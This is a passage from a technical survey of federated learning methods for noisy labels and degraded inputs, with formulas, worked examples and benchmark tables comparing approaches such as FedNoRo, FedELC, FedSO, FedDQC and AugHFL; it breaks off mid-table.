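| Model's probability for the label | Cross-entropy | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Compared with the label at 0.50, the label with a probability of 0.02 has about twice the effect under cross-entropy and about an eighth of the effect under symmetric cross-entropy.

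The drawback is that correct labels on difficult images also start with low probabilities. With ten classes, an untrained model gives each label a probability of about 0.1, and the factor $0.1+A\,p_j$ is 1.02. With 100 classes, the probability is about 0.01 and the factor is only 0.19, so learning starts slowly. On CIFAR-100N with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, symmetric cross-entropy scored 18.6 points below FedAvg in the FNBench results of Jiang and colleagues, but 2.9 points above it in those of Peng, Zeng and colleagues, whose clients made 25 times as many passes over their data. The networks and participation rates also differed, but an operator who can run only a few rounds should be wary of this loss when there are many classes.

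### Co-teaching

Small-loss selection assumes that a record with a high loss probably has a wrong label. Co-teaching applies this idea with two networks that start from different random parameters:

1. Each network computes its loss on every record in a batch.
2. It selects the records with the lowest losses.
3. The other network trains on those records.

Because the networks start differently, they make somewhat different mistakes, and each can filter out errors that the other would have memorised. Running two networks doubles the computation, and clients must send both models.

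Co-teaching comes from central training. *FedCova* (2026), which handles noisy labels by redesigning the loss, points out that such techniques are harder to apply when the server can't see the records. Noise rates that differ between clients are a particular problem. Jiang and colleagues set Co-teaching to discard 20% of records at every client. At a client with no wrong labels, this removes 20% of the good data, probably the most difficult images. At a client with 80% wrong labels, 75% of the remaining labels are wrong even if every discarded record was mislabelled.

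### Finding noisy clients with FedNoRo

When noise rates differ between clients, it makes sense to find the noisy clients first. A client's average loss can be a misleading sign of label noise, because some classes are harder than others. For example, a client with only correct labels could have a higher average loss than a client with many wrong labels if the first mostly holds cats, which are hard for the model to classify, and the second mostly holds trucks, which are easy.

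| | Share of cats | Loss on cats | Loss on trucks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A (clean) | 90% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.11 |
| Client B (noisy) | 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

A has the higher average loss, although B does worse on both classes. *FedNoRo* (2023), written for federations with both rare classes and unequal noise rates, avoids this by comparing clients class by class. Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, describe the procedure, which their own method also uses:

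1. Clients train a model with FedAvg for a warm-up period. They add the logarithm of each class's local share to its score before computing the loss, so that common classes don't dominate.
2. Each client sends the server its average loss for every class.
3. The server fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to these lists. This statistical model describes the clients as two overlapping clusters, one relatively clean and the other relatively noisy.
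4. The two groups then train with different losses.

The server also gives noisy clients less weight if their models are far from the others. It measures each noisy client's distance to the nearest model and rescales the distances to a number $D_i$ between 0 and 1. The client's weight is proportional to $n_i e^{-D_i}$. Clean clients have $D_i=0$ and the most distant noisy client has $D_i=1$, so that noisy client still gets 37% of the weight of a clean client of the same size.

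The method needs access to each client's losses, which ordinary secure aggregation would hide from the server. It also always looks for two groups, even if all clients have similar noise rates. A detector with a fixed threshold can fail in the opposite way, by flagging no one. In tests by Peng, Zeng and colleagues where every client had 40% wrong labels, FedNed's detector never flagged any client, and FedNed scored almost exactly the same as FedAvg on the CIFAR datasets.

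### Correcting labels

Other methods try to recover the true label so that the client can still use the record. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) first looks for noisy clients by measuring how many dimensions the model's predictions occupy on each client's data, then uses the loss of each record to find wrong labels at those clients. The method trains in several stages, and Jiang and colleagues note that it is hard to choose how many rounds to give each stage.

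FedELC, the method of Jiang, Xue and colleagues, starts from FedNoRo's division of clients and learns new labels during ordinary training. At each noisy client, every record gets an adjustable set of class probabilities $y$, which initially puts almost all the weight on the recorded label $\hat y$. The client trains the model and $y$ together by minimising

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+0.2\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+0.5\,H(p).$$

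The first term measures disagreement between the prediction $p$ and the adjustable label $y$. The second keeps $y$ close to the recorded label, and the third (the entropy of the prediction) encourages confident predictions.

After local training, the client averages the prediction with the learned label, multiplies the result by ten and turns it back into probabilities. Suppose that a record carries the label "cat", the learned label is 60% cat and 40% dog, and the model predicts 10% cat and 90% dog. The average is 35% cat and 65% dog. If these are the only two classes, the corrected label is 95% dog, since

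$$\frac{e^{6.5}}{e^{6.5}+e^{3.5}}=0.95.$$

This turns moderate doubt about a label into a confident correction, which helps if the model is right but adds a new error if it is wrong. Training at noisy clients takes about 30% longer.

How much correction improves on FedNoRo depends on how the data is split among clients. In FNBench's CIFAR-10 tests with artificial noise, FedELC beat FedNoRo by less than 1.6 points in every Dirichlet split. When each client had only five blocks of images sorted by class, the gain ranged from 2.5 to 7.8 points.

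*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) relabels noisy clients' data using information from clean clients. It identifies clean clients by how consistent the features of each class are, then sends their main feature directions to the noisy clients as a reference. This could help a client whose own labels are too poor to learn from, provided its classes look the same as those on the clean clients.

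### How the methods compare

No method is best overall in the FNBench results of Jiang and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, except for Clothing1M, where it gives the best accuracy reached during training. The CIFAR columns use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and the news column uses 1.0. Percentages in the headings are maximum rates of symmetric noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% | CIFAR-100N | News, 80% | Clothing1M |
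|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.69 | 44.47 | 39.59 | 26.07 | 55.56 | 58.77 | 69.26 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.29 | 53.24 | 35.92 | 32.06 | 36.97 | 59.47 | 69.61 |
| Co-teaching | 63.46 | 43.59 | 46.28 | 30.70 | 53.01 | 58.67 | 69.78 |
| SELFIE | 63.14 | 49.52 | 43.37 | 29.10 | 53.12 | 16.13 | 69.97 |
| FedNoRo | 71.33 | 57.34 | 40.25 | 31.37 | 49.54 | 59.77 | 70.54 |
| FedELC | 71.55 | 57.67 | 39.40 | 32.11 | 53.02 | 57.89 | 71.64 |
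| RFL | 46.57 | 19.28 | 5.17 | 3.14 | 10.27 | 28.07 | 71.77 |

FedELC had the highest score of all 18 methods in nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 settings with artificial noise, but in only two of the 12 CIFAR-100 settings. Co-teaching came first in six of those 12 CIFAR-100 settings.

FedAvg is hard to beat when noise is mild and clients are fairly similar, so a specialized method is most useful when noise is heavy or classes are very unevenly distributed. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 and noise rates of up to 40%, FedAvg was at most 1.4 points behind the best method for every type of noise. At 80% symmetric noise, it was 13.5 points behind. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose labels contain human errors, FedAvg scored highest of all 18 methods when the data was evenly split, even though about 40% of labels were wrong. In the split with sorted blocks, FedELC beat it by 14.0 points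 on CIFAR-10N and 8.9 on CIFAR-100N.

RFL had the most extreme results, coming first on Clothing1M with 71.77% but scoring between 1.1% and 7.3% on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise. In RFL, each client sends its average features for every class, and the server combines these into shared class centres that guide training. A Clothing1M client has 10,000 photos in 14 classes, or about 700 per class, and starts with a pretrained network. A CIFAR-100 client has about five images per class and starts from scratch, so its averages are probably too unreliable to help. Class averages can also reveal private information about a client's data. FedELC was only 0.13 points behind on Clothing1M, so that result is a weak reason to choose RFL.

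The methods rank differently again on text. The news task has four classes, so guessing would score about 25. SELFIE, which gradually adds relabelled records to training, scored below that with heavy noise, and JointOptim, another label-correction method, scored 31.9. Symmetric cross-entropy was best with milder symmetric noise and with pair flips. FedProx was best with heavy symmetric noise, scoring 61.8, although it has no special treatment for wrong labels. It therefore belongs in any comparison as a second simple baseline.

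Co-teaching's text scores are also somewhat inflated. Its two networks' scores often differed by 10 to 20 points, and Jiang and colleagues reported the higher one. An operator would need correctly labelled test data to know which network to use.

Results also depend on the choice of network. FedLSR, which trains clients to give consistent predictions, scored 70.7 on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network but 31.9 with the 50-layer one, while FedAvg's score fell by only about two points. An operator should therefore repeat the comparison with the network they plan to use.

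### FedSO's second opinion

FedSO, the method of Peng, Zeng and colleagues, tries to avoid the problem of judging labels with a model that has memorised them. It has five steps:

1. Clients train a network together on their images without using any labels, so that it learns general features.
2. Each client splits its data into halves A and B. All clients train one "teacher" model on their A halves and another on their B halves with FedAvg.
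3. Each teacher scores the half that it did not train on. These are called out-of-fold predictions.
4. Each client estimates its own class mix and transition matrix, then computes the probability that each label is correct. This probability is the label's trust.
5. All clients train the final model, called the student, on every original label, weighted by its trust.

Duplicate images stay in the same half, as do all scans from one patient. Otherwise a teacher could recognise a record it was supposed to assess independently.

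The calculation in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Let $q_c$ be the teacher's probability that the image belongs to class $c$, and $m_c$ its average probability for that class. The client has an estimated share $\pi_c$ of class $c$ and an estimated probability $T_{cj}$ of labelling that class as $j$. The trust in label $j$ is

$$w=\frac{(q_j/m_j)\,\pi_j\,T_{jj}}{\sum_c (q_c/m_c)\,\pi_c\,T_{cj}}.$$

The numerator covers the case where the label is right. The denominator sums over every true class that could have led to this label. Dividing by $m_c$ removes the teacher's general bias toward common classes, and the client's own class mix replaces it.

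The client doesn't have the true classes, so it estimates its class mix and transition matrix with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with rough values and uses them to calculate how likely each true class is for every record. It then adds up these probabilities to get better values, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. FedSO assumes that at least half of the labels of each true class are right, which prevents the algorithm from swapping two classes.

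### Same prediction, different trust

This example shows why the client's labelling habits matter. There are 100 equally common classes, and two clients each have wrong labels on 40% of their images. Both have labelled an image "cat", but the teacher gives "cat" a probability of only 0.05.

The first client spreads its errors evenly over all 99 other classes. It labels a true cat correctly 60% of the time and labels any other class "cat" with a probability of $0.4/99=0.004$. The trust is

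$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.004}\approx0.89.$$

The second client sends all errors of a class to a single label. Suppose that the teacher's other 0.95 is on "dog", and that this client's mislabelled dogs all become "cat". Then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.6}{0.05\times0.6+0.95\times0.4}\approx0.07.$$

The teacher's confidence in both labels is equally low. But at the first client, dogs are rarely mislabelled "cat", so the picture is more likely to be an unusual cat. At the second, many dogs are mislabelled "cat", so the picture is probably a dog. If the second client's dogs were mislabelled "horse" instead, the formula would give the label "cat" a trust of 1.

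The student multiplies each record's symmetric cross-entropy by $w/\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average trust over all clients. Peng, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with exact trust values, this weighting gives the same average loss as training only on the correctly labelled records. This can still differ from training on clean data, because difficult images will be underrepresented if people mislabel them more often.

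### Main results

FedSO scored highest on all five datasets that Peng, Zeng and colleagues tested. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for the brain scans, where they are the share of cases of each bleeding type that the model recognised, averaged across types.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Best competitor | FedSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.77 | 83.70 (FedRG) | 87.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.67 | 64.55 (FedRG) | 68.03 |
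| Brain scans | 26.68 | 43.14 (FedRG) | 49.31 |
| CIFAR-10N | 69.11 | 79.50 (symmetric cross-entropy) | 83.54 |
| CIFAR-100N | 50.91 | 58.55 (FedRG) | 61.39 |

Much of FedSO's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from its label-free pretraining, since the lead shrank when other methods started from the same pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, its 3.5-point lead did not shrink in the same test. FedSO also stayed ahead of three competing methods when the CIFAR images were divided among 10, 50 or 100 clients.

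On the brain scans, the average does not show how poorly FedSO detects epidural bleeds, the rarest type in the training data. FedSO recognised only 5.2% of them, compared with 9.6% for the strongest competitor, and neither model would be usable for finding them.

### When Bayes' rule helps and when it hurts

Peng, Zeng and colleagues ran an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time, and found that the held-out teachers are essential. They compared predictions from the teacher that had trained on a label with those from the other teacher. They used the teacher's probability as the trust either directly or after putting it through the Bayes formula. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent.

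| Source of the prediction | Formula | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that trained on the label | No | 86.23 | 64.96 |
| Teacher that trained on the label | Yes | 85.49 | 63.30 |
| Other teacher | No | 85.78 | 61.41 |
| Other teacher | Yes | 87.84 | 68.03 |
| No weighting | | 82.14 | 62.41 |

The formula raised accuracy by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100 with out-of-fold predictions and lowered it by 1.7 with predictions from the teacher that had trained on the label. This follows from writing the formula in terms of odds:

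$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\times\lambda.$$

Here $q_j$ is the teacher's probability for the label, and $\lambda$ depends on the client's labelling patterns and on which other classes get high probability from the teacher. For the first client in the cat example, $\lambda$ is 148.5. With that value, if the teacher has partly memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.5, the formula raises the trust to 0.993. On CIFAR-100, the formula accepted 96.7% of wrong labels when the teacher had trained on them.

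Out-of-fold predictions without the formula have the opposite problem. They rejected 70.9% of the correct labels on CIFAR-100, because the teacher was often unsure about difficult images. The student was then less accurate than with no weighting. The full method accepted 8.4% of wrong labels and rejected 11.7% of correct ones.

The trust values also worked better as weights than as a guide for correcting labels. Replacing distrusted labels with the most likely class lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a client may have good evidence that a label is wrong without knowing which of the other 99 is right.

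Most of the benefit of client-specific estimates came from the class mix. When clients shared one transition matrix but kept their own class mixes, accuracy fell by only 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100. When they shared a class mix but kept their own matrices, it fell by 0.78 and 1.06 points. Under the noise spectrum, only one CIFAR-100 client had a single target label for each class, so separate matrices were of little use in that test.

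Using the local class mix makes FedSO more likely to reject labels that are rare at a client. On CIFAR-100, among labels that a client used less than half as often as the federation did, FedSO rejected 32.5% of the correct ones, compared with 14.3% when it used a shared class mix. Most of these rare labels were wrong, so rejecting more of them helped overall, but a hospital with a few genuine cases of a rare disease could lose some of them from training.

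### FedSO's assumptions

The formula assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class. Human errors also depend on the image, and people at different clients make the same mistakes. FedSO's trust ranked a correct label above a wrong one 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-100, but 88.9% of the time on CIFAR-100N, which has human errors. The assumption that at least half of each class has correct labels was also false for 25 of CIFAR-100N's 100 classes. FedSO still beat its competitors on that dataset, so moderate violations of these assumptions don't make it useless.

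It also assumes that a class looks the same at every client. None of the tests examines what happens when it doesn't, because even the brain scans came from one collection that the researchers divided artificially. Hospital C from the first section shows the risk. Its patients' shadows are usually harmless scars, but a teacher trained across all three hospitals gives disease a probability of 0.74. Suppose FedSO concludes that C labels half of its diseased patients as healthy and never makes the opposite mistake. If C's estimated class mix matches the teacher's average, the trust in a correct "healthy" label is

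$$\frac{0.26\times1}{0.26\times1+0.74\times0.5}\approx0.41.$$

The method would then treat a real difference between patients as a labelling habit. Peng, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: a model given only images can't distinguish an error from a local labelling convention.

### The cost of a second opinion

Training FedSO's two teachers for 20 rounds each instead of 60 gave almost the same result. On CIFAR-10, this would cut total computation from about 354 rounds to 318 and communication from 420 rounds to 340. Most of the remaining extra work is pretraining, which a federation could perhaps avoid by starting from a public model.

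FedSO suits institutions better than phones. Its main tests had 20 clients that all took part in every round, and each client must store its trust values between stages. The server needs only model averages and a few sums. Transition matrices and trust values never leave the client, so FedSO should be easier to combine with secure aggregation than FedNoRo.

### Low-quality text

Federated fine-tuning of language models needs different checks, because a text answer has no fixed list of classes and can be bad in many ways. In instruction tuning, a language model learns from pairs of questions and answers. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, score each pair by how much the question helps the model predict the answer:

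$$s(q,a)=L(a)-L(a\mid q).$$

$L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a\mid q)$ is its loss when it also sees the question. If these are 60 and 40, the score is 20. If the answer belongs to another question, they might be 60 and 61, for a score of −1.

Each client removes pairs that score below a shared threshold. Training then proceeds in stages, starting with the highest-scoring pairs, and clients rescore the remaining pairs before each stage. Scoring adds about 1% to the training time and doesn't require clients to send any text.

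Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 8,000 question-answer pairs held by five clients. They damaged half of the pairs in various ways. The table shows accuracy on medical questions from PubMedQA. Plain FedAvg reached about 75% when trained on undamaged data.

| Damage | FedAvg | FedDQC | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 68.1 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
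| Words deleted | 69.1 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Answers cut short | 73.0 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| Words substituted | 72.0 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| Random noise in the text | 73.4 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.1 | 71.1 |

FedDQC worked best on swapped answers, which its score is designed to detect. A simple filter based on the text's predictability did better than FedDQC on deleted words. FedDQC gained only 0.3 points on random noise.

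Swapped answers can also be partly correct. PubMedQA answers end in a yes or no, and in the example that Du and colleagues print, both the right and the wrong answer end in "yes". This may be one reason accuracy fell by only seven points when half the answers were swapped. On mathematics problems, FedDQC scored 29.0%, compared with 20.5% for FedAvg and 24.4% for the next-best filter. That test had only 245 questions, so each score has a standard error of almost three points, and FedDQC's lead over the other filter could be due to chance.

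Filtering can also remove useful text. When Du and colleagues divided undamaged mathematics data by score, training on the higher-scoring part gave 25.6% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for the full set. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), a study of central training, warns against using any single quality measure as a universal filter, since some measures undervalue short but correct answers. A federation with one client that writes unusually short answers should check how much of that client's data a filter would discard.

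Damage may also affect whole clients. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) presents CLAIR, a method for finding contaminated clients when models are fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by having each client train only a small set of extra parameters. CLAIR separates the clients' changes to these parameters into a shared pattern and large deviations at a few clients. It identified contaminated clients accurately when a model learned to copy text, but copying is a much simpler task than answering medical questions. The evidence for filtering individual pairs is stronger, because Du and colleagues also tested FedDQC on real chatbot conversations held by five clients. Training on the highest-scoring 70% of conversations gave a rating of 4.78 on the MT-Bench test, compared with 4.48 for training on all of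 them.

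## Training on degraded inputs

A model can still learn from a blurred photo of a cat if the photo is correctly labelled "cat", so degraded images often need no defence. In 2019, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues suggested in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that FedAvg might be inherently robust to small amounts of noise, and later experiments mostly support this. Scott and colleagues added random pixel noise in 24 combinations of dataset, number of noisy clients and share of noisy images, and average accuracy didn't fall in any of them.

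Severe damage is different, especially if it leaves a client with no good images. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) blurred images or reduced their contrast at 15 of 20 clients. They trained with FedNova, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for clients taking different numbers of training steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

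| Images damaged at each faulty client | CIFAR-10, medium severity | CIFAR-10, high severity | CIFAR-100, medium severity | CIFAR-100, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| 80% | 90.0 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 61.0 |
| 100% | 88.0 | 81.5 | 60.9 | 49.5 |

At high severity, raising the share of damaged images from 80% to 100% lowered accuracy by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, far more than raising it from 50% to 80% did. A fault that affects every image from a site's only camera is therefore more worrying than an intermittent one.

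### Varied images and consistent predictions

*Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning under Data Corruption* (Fang, Ye and Yang, 2023) introduces AugHFL, a method that makes each client's training less sensitive to corrupted data. Its four clients each use a different network design, so a server cannot average their parameters. Instead, each client trains its model to bring its predictions on 5,000 unlabeled public images closer to those of the other clients.

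On its own data, each client creates altered versions of every training image:

1. It applies a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating or shifting the image.
2. It repeats this to get three altered images and blends them using random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original.

If $a_i$ is the $i$-th chain of operations, the new image is

$$x'=\eta x+(1-\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,a_i(x),$$

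where the weights $w_i$ add up to one and $\eta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The recipe comes from AugMix, a method for central training. Fang and colleagues chose operations that differ from the corruptions in their test, so the model doesn't simply practise on the test's own faults.

A consistency loss then penalises the model for giving different answers to versions of the same image. Let $p$ be the prediction for the original, $p'$ and $p''$ the predictions for two altered versions, and $\bar p$ the average of the three. The client minimises

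$$\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+12\times\frac{1}{3}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,\bar p)\right].$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy with the recorded label $y$. $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Suppose the model gives "horse" a probability of 90% for the original and one altered version but only 30% for the other altered version, and gives the remaining probability to "deer" each time. If the label is "horse", the cross-entropy is 0.11 and the consistency term is 2.29, so in this case the client mostly trains the model to make the same prediction for all three versions.

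AugHFL also weights the clients. Each client damages the public images at random to make two corrupted copies of the set, then measures how much its predictions change. If $f_k$ is client $k$'s predictions on the original public images and $f_{k,1}$ and $f_{k,2}$ are those on the damaged copies, its reliability and weight are

$$R_k=\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(f_{k,1}\,\|\,f_k)+\mathrm{KL}(f_{k,2}\,\|\,f_k)},\qquad W_k=\frac{R_k}{\sum_i R_i}.$$

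For example, if the denominators of $R_k$ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the four clients, the weights are 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%.

This score measures consistency but not correctness, so a model that gave the same answer for every image would get unlimited reliability. The paper's update formula also conflicts with its stated aim of learning more from reliable clients. As printed, the formula multiplies $W_k$ by the loss with which client $k$ learns from the others, so a reliable client learns more from everyone, including unreliable clients.

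### Where AugHFL's gain comes from

In the main ablation, each client had 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them with a random type and severity of corruption. The table shows the average accuracy of the four clients' models, in per cent.

| Training | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 62.94 | 58.01 |
| Collaboration | 60.13 | 56.08 |
| Collaboration and client weights | 60.47 | 56.82 |
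| The same with augmentation | 66.19 | 57.44 |
| The same with augmentation and the consistency loss | 73.17 | 68.52 |

On clean test images, collaboration lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, and the client weights recovered only 0.3 points. Augmentation and the consistency loss together added 12.7 points. Augmentation needs the consistency loss, because without it, augmentation lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when none of the training images were corrupted. With the same uncorrupted training data, the full method scored 77.9%, about the same as clients training alone.

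The table has no row for augmentation without collaboration, so it can't show whether the clients benefited from working together. If collaboration still lowered scores by 2.8 points, clients that used augmentation alone would reach about 76% and be better off outside the federation. But models trained with augmentation may be better teachers, in which case collaboration might help. A fair comparison would give clients training alone as many passes over their data as the collaborating ones.

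The experiment also doesn't represent a case where one hospital has bad data and the others have good data, because all four clients had the same share of corrupted images. This left little difference between clients for the weights to reflect.

A follow-up, *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* (Fang, Ye and Du, 2025), attributes the gain instead to restricting which clients learn from each other. In its method, RAHFL, a client learns only from clients whose models are at least as accurate as its own. With half of the images corrupted, this change alone raised accuracy on clean images from 62.94% to 79.13%. Augmentation added 1.0 point, and an additional loss term that groups images of the same class added 0.9.

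Choosing better partners may not have produced all of this gain. The most accurate client in a round has no other client to learn from, yet both of the strongest models improved by more than 11 points. The 79.13% is also higher than the 77.98% that clients reached alone on undamaged data.

Extra local training may explain part of the gain. In each round, RAHFL's clients make a full pass over their own data, while AugHFL's make half a pass, according to its formula. The RAHFL table repeats AugHFL's scores for training alone and for ordinary collaboration. RAHFL also uses part of the test set to choose each client's partners, which can inflate the score. The 2025 ablation again has no row for augmentation without collaboration.

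### Giving bad clients less weight

*FedAgain*, the kidney-stone method, leaves local training unchanged and adjusts the average instead. In each round, a client measures the loss $E_k$ of the incoming shared model on its own validation images. After training, the server measures the distance $D_k$ between the client's model and the shared one. The client's trust score and its weight are

$$T_k=\frac{1}{E_kD_k+0.001},\qquad \hat T_k=\frac{T_k}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

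The amount of data at a client plays no part. The invented example below has ten hospitals, eight of them ordinary.

| Hospital | $E_k$ | $D_k$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary hospital | 0.4 | 1.0 | 11.2% |
| Faulty camera | 0.6 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Good camera, unusual patients | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.3% |

Like ARFL's loss-based weights, trust scores can't distinguish bad data from rare data. The hospital with unusual patients gets half the weight of the one with the faulty camera.

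The published tests may not use both signals, because the corruption affects only training images. If the validation images were clean, $E_k$ could not reveal a fault directly. Instead of $E_k$, an earlier version of FedAgain used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each image. That error depends only on the image, so it could reveal a fault without the label.

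The medical results show that FedAgain can beat plain averaging, but they do not show that it beats a simpler robust rule. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over seven sets of kidney-stone images. Bulyan is a robust rule that selects a group of similar models, then combines them with a trimmed mean or median.

| Rule | Light corruption | Moderate corruption | Heavy corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
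| FedAvg | 75.3 | 69.6 | 68.1 |
| Median | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Bulyan | 76.0 | 73.6 | 64.6 |
| FedAgain | About 75 | 72.7 | 72.9 |

The median did better than FedAgain under moderate and heavy corruption. *FedAgain* discounts this result, claiming that the median requires knowing the number of Byzantine clients, but the coordinate-wise median does not. When 30% of clients were faulty at severity 3, the median also scored higher than FedAgain on evenly split data (79.3% to 78.7%) and on a Dirichlet split (72.9% to 71.8%). When each client specialised in two classes, FedAgain scored one point higher than the median, but FedAvg scored slightly higher than both. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, and the inconsistent descriptions of the corruption make all the scores less reliable.

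The tests with different numbers of clients and those on the standard datasets compare FedAgain only with FedAvg. With 20 clients, FedAgain led by 5.4 points on one private dataset and 8.3 on the other, but trailed by 2.3 on the public one. On the standard datasets, both methods exceeded 99.1% on MNIST, while FedAgain's lead on CIFAR-10 grew as corruption increased. Because these tests leave out the median, they don't show that the trust score is worth its extra complexity.

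### Scoring input quality

FedNS, the method of Li, Funk and colleagues, looks for bad inputs once, at the start of training:

1. After the first round of local training, each client measures the size of the loss gradient in the network's last layer for each batch of images, and sends these numbers to the server.
2. The server divides the clients into two groups by K-means clustering and treats the group with larger gradients as clean.
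3. In later rounds, the server multiplies the clean clients' updates by one factor and the noisy clients' updates by a smaller one.

With batches of 16 or 32 images, FedNS classified all 20 clients correctly on evenly split data from CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. When 15 clients had only severely damaged images, FedNS raised FedAvg's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.8% to 63.9% on PathMNIST. It raised FedNova's accuracy from 81.5% to 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 80.8% on PathMNIST.

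Scoring clients only once keeps overhead low, but a client whose camera breaks later in training will keep its full weight. K-means also splits the clients into two groups even if all of them are clean. FedNS makes little difference when the damage is milder. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when half of the images at faulty clients had medium damage.

Another possible score is the model's uncertainty, which Scott and colleagues compared with label mismatch. To measure uncertainty, they ran the model 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, then averaged the entropy of the predictions (how widely each prediction spreads its probability over the classes). On CIFAR-10, this score ranked a client with noisy images as more suspicious than a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the model's accuracy on the client's own labels. On SVHN, a set of house-number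 photos, both scores reached 90%.

However, the noise detected with this score had done no harm, so giving those clients less weight would have wasted useful images. Before acting on a quality score, an operator should confirm on trusted data that the suspicious clients are lowering accuracy.

### Losing data that only one client has

Even when bad images do lower accuracy, removing them completely can make the model worse. Li, Funk and colleagues varied the factor for noisy clients' updates while keeping the factor for clean clients at 2. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 15 noisy clients out of 20:

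| Factor for noisy clients | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even data | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Uneven data | 75.3 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 81.3 |

Excluding the noisy clients lowered accuracy compared with using a factor of 1.0, by 1.5 points on even data and 6.0 on uneven data. The factors don't add up to a fixed total, so they also change the overall size of each update. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since moving from 0 to 0.1 increases the total weight by only 15% but raises accuracy by 4.4 points on even data. Excluding one client in ten would probably reduce accuracy less than excluding 15 in 20.

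The loss depends on which classes the faulty client holds. If it has a share $s_c$ of all images in class $c$, and the server multiplies its weight by $r$, the remaining influence of that class is

$$1-s_c(1-r).$$

Suppose one of ten hospitals has a faulty camera, and the server cuts its weight to 15% of normal by using a factor of 0.3 instead of 2. The hospital has 10% of the images of a common type of kidney stone, so images of that type keep 91.5% of their combined influence on the model. It also has 90% of the images of a rare type, which keep only 23.5%. Average accuracy might improve while the model loses most of its ability to recognise the rare stone.

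Down-weighting is safer when other clients have many images of the same classes, or when the damage has destroyed the information. A black frame labelled "uric acid" contains no information about uric acid stones. A blurred image is worth keeping if a doctor could still recognise the stone, particularly if the hospital will keep using the same camera.

### Good training images and bad test images

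Sometimes clients have good training images, but the model later receives bad ones, for example because a lens gets dirty. Augmentation during training can prepare the model, but phones and other small devices may lack the resources for it. In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag tested AugMix on a small computer of the kind used in robots and cameras. Running it at the clients took 2.6 times as long as FedAvg and used 2.9 times the energy and 2.6 times the memory.

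DART moves this work to the server, which uses public images without labels. Every 200 rounds, the server makes two copies of the shared model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, trains on the public images to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)+10\,\mathrm{JS}(p_s,p_s',p_s'').$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the two models' predictions for an original image, and $p_s'$ and $p_s''$ are the student's predictions for altered versions. The first term preserves what the model learned from the clients. $\mathrm{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the same average of three divergences that AugHFL uses. The student then replaces the shared model.

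The experiments used 100 clients with clean CIFAR-10 images and a server with images from CIFAR-100. The table gives percentage accuracies on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C. The first two columns are for a nearly even split (Dirichlet parameter of 100), and the last two are for a parameter of 1.

| Method | Clean, nearly even | Corrupted, nearly even | Clean, uneven | Corrupted, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
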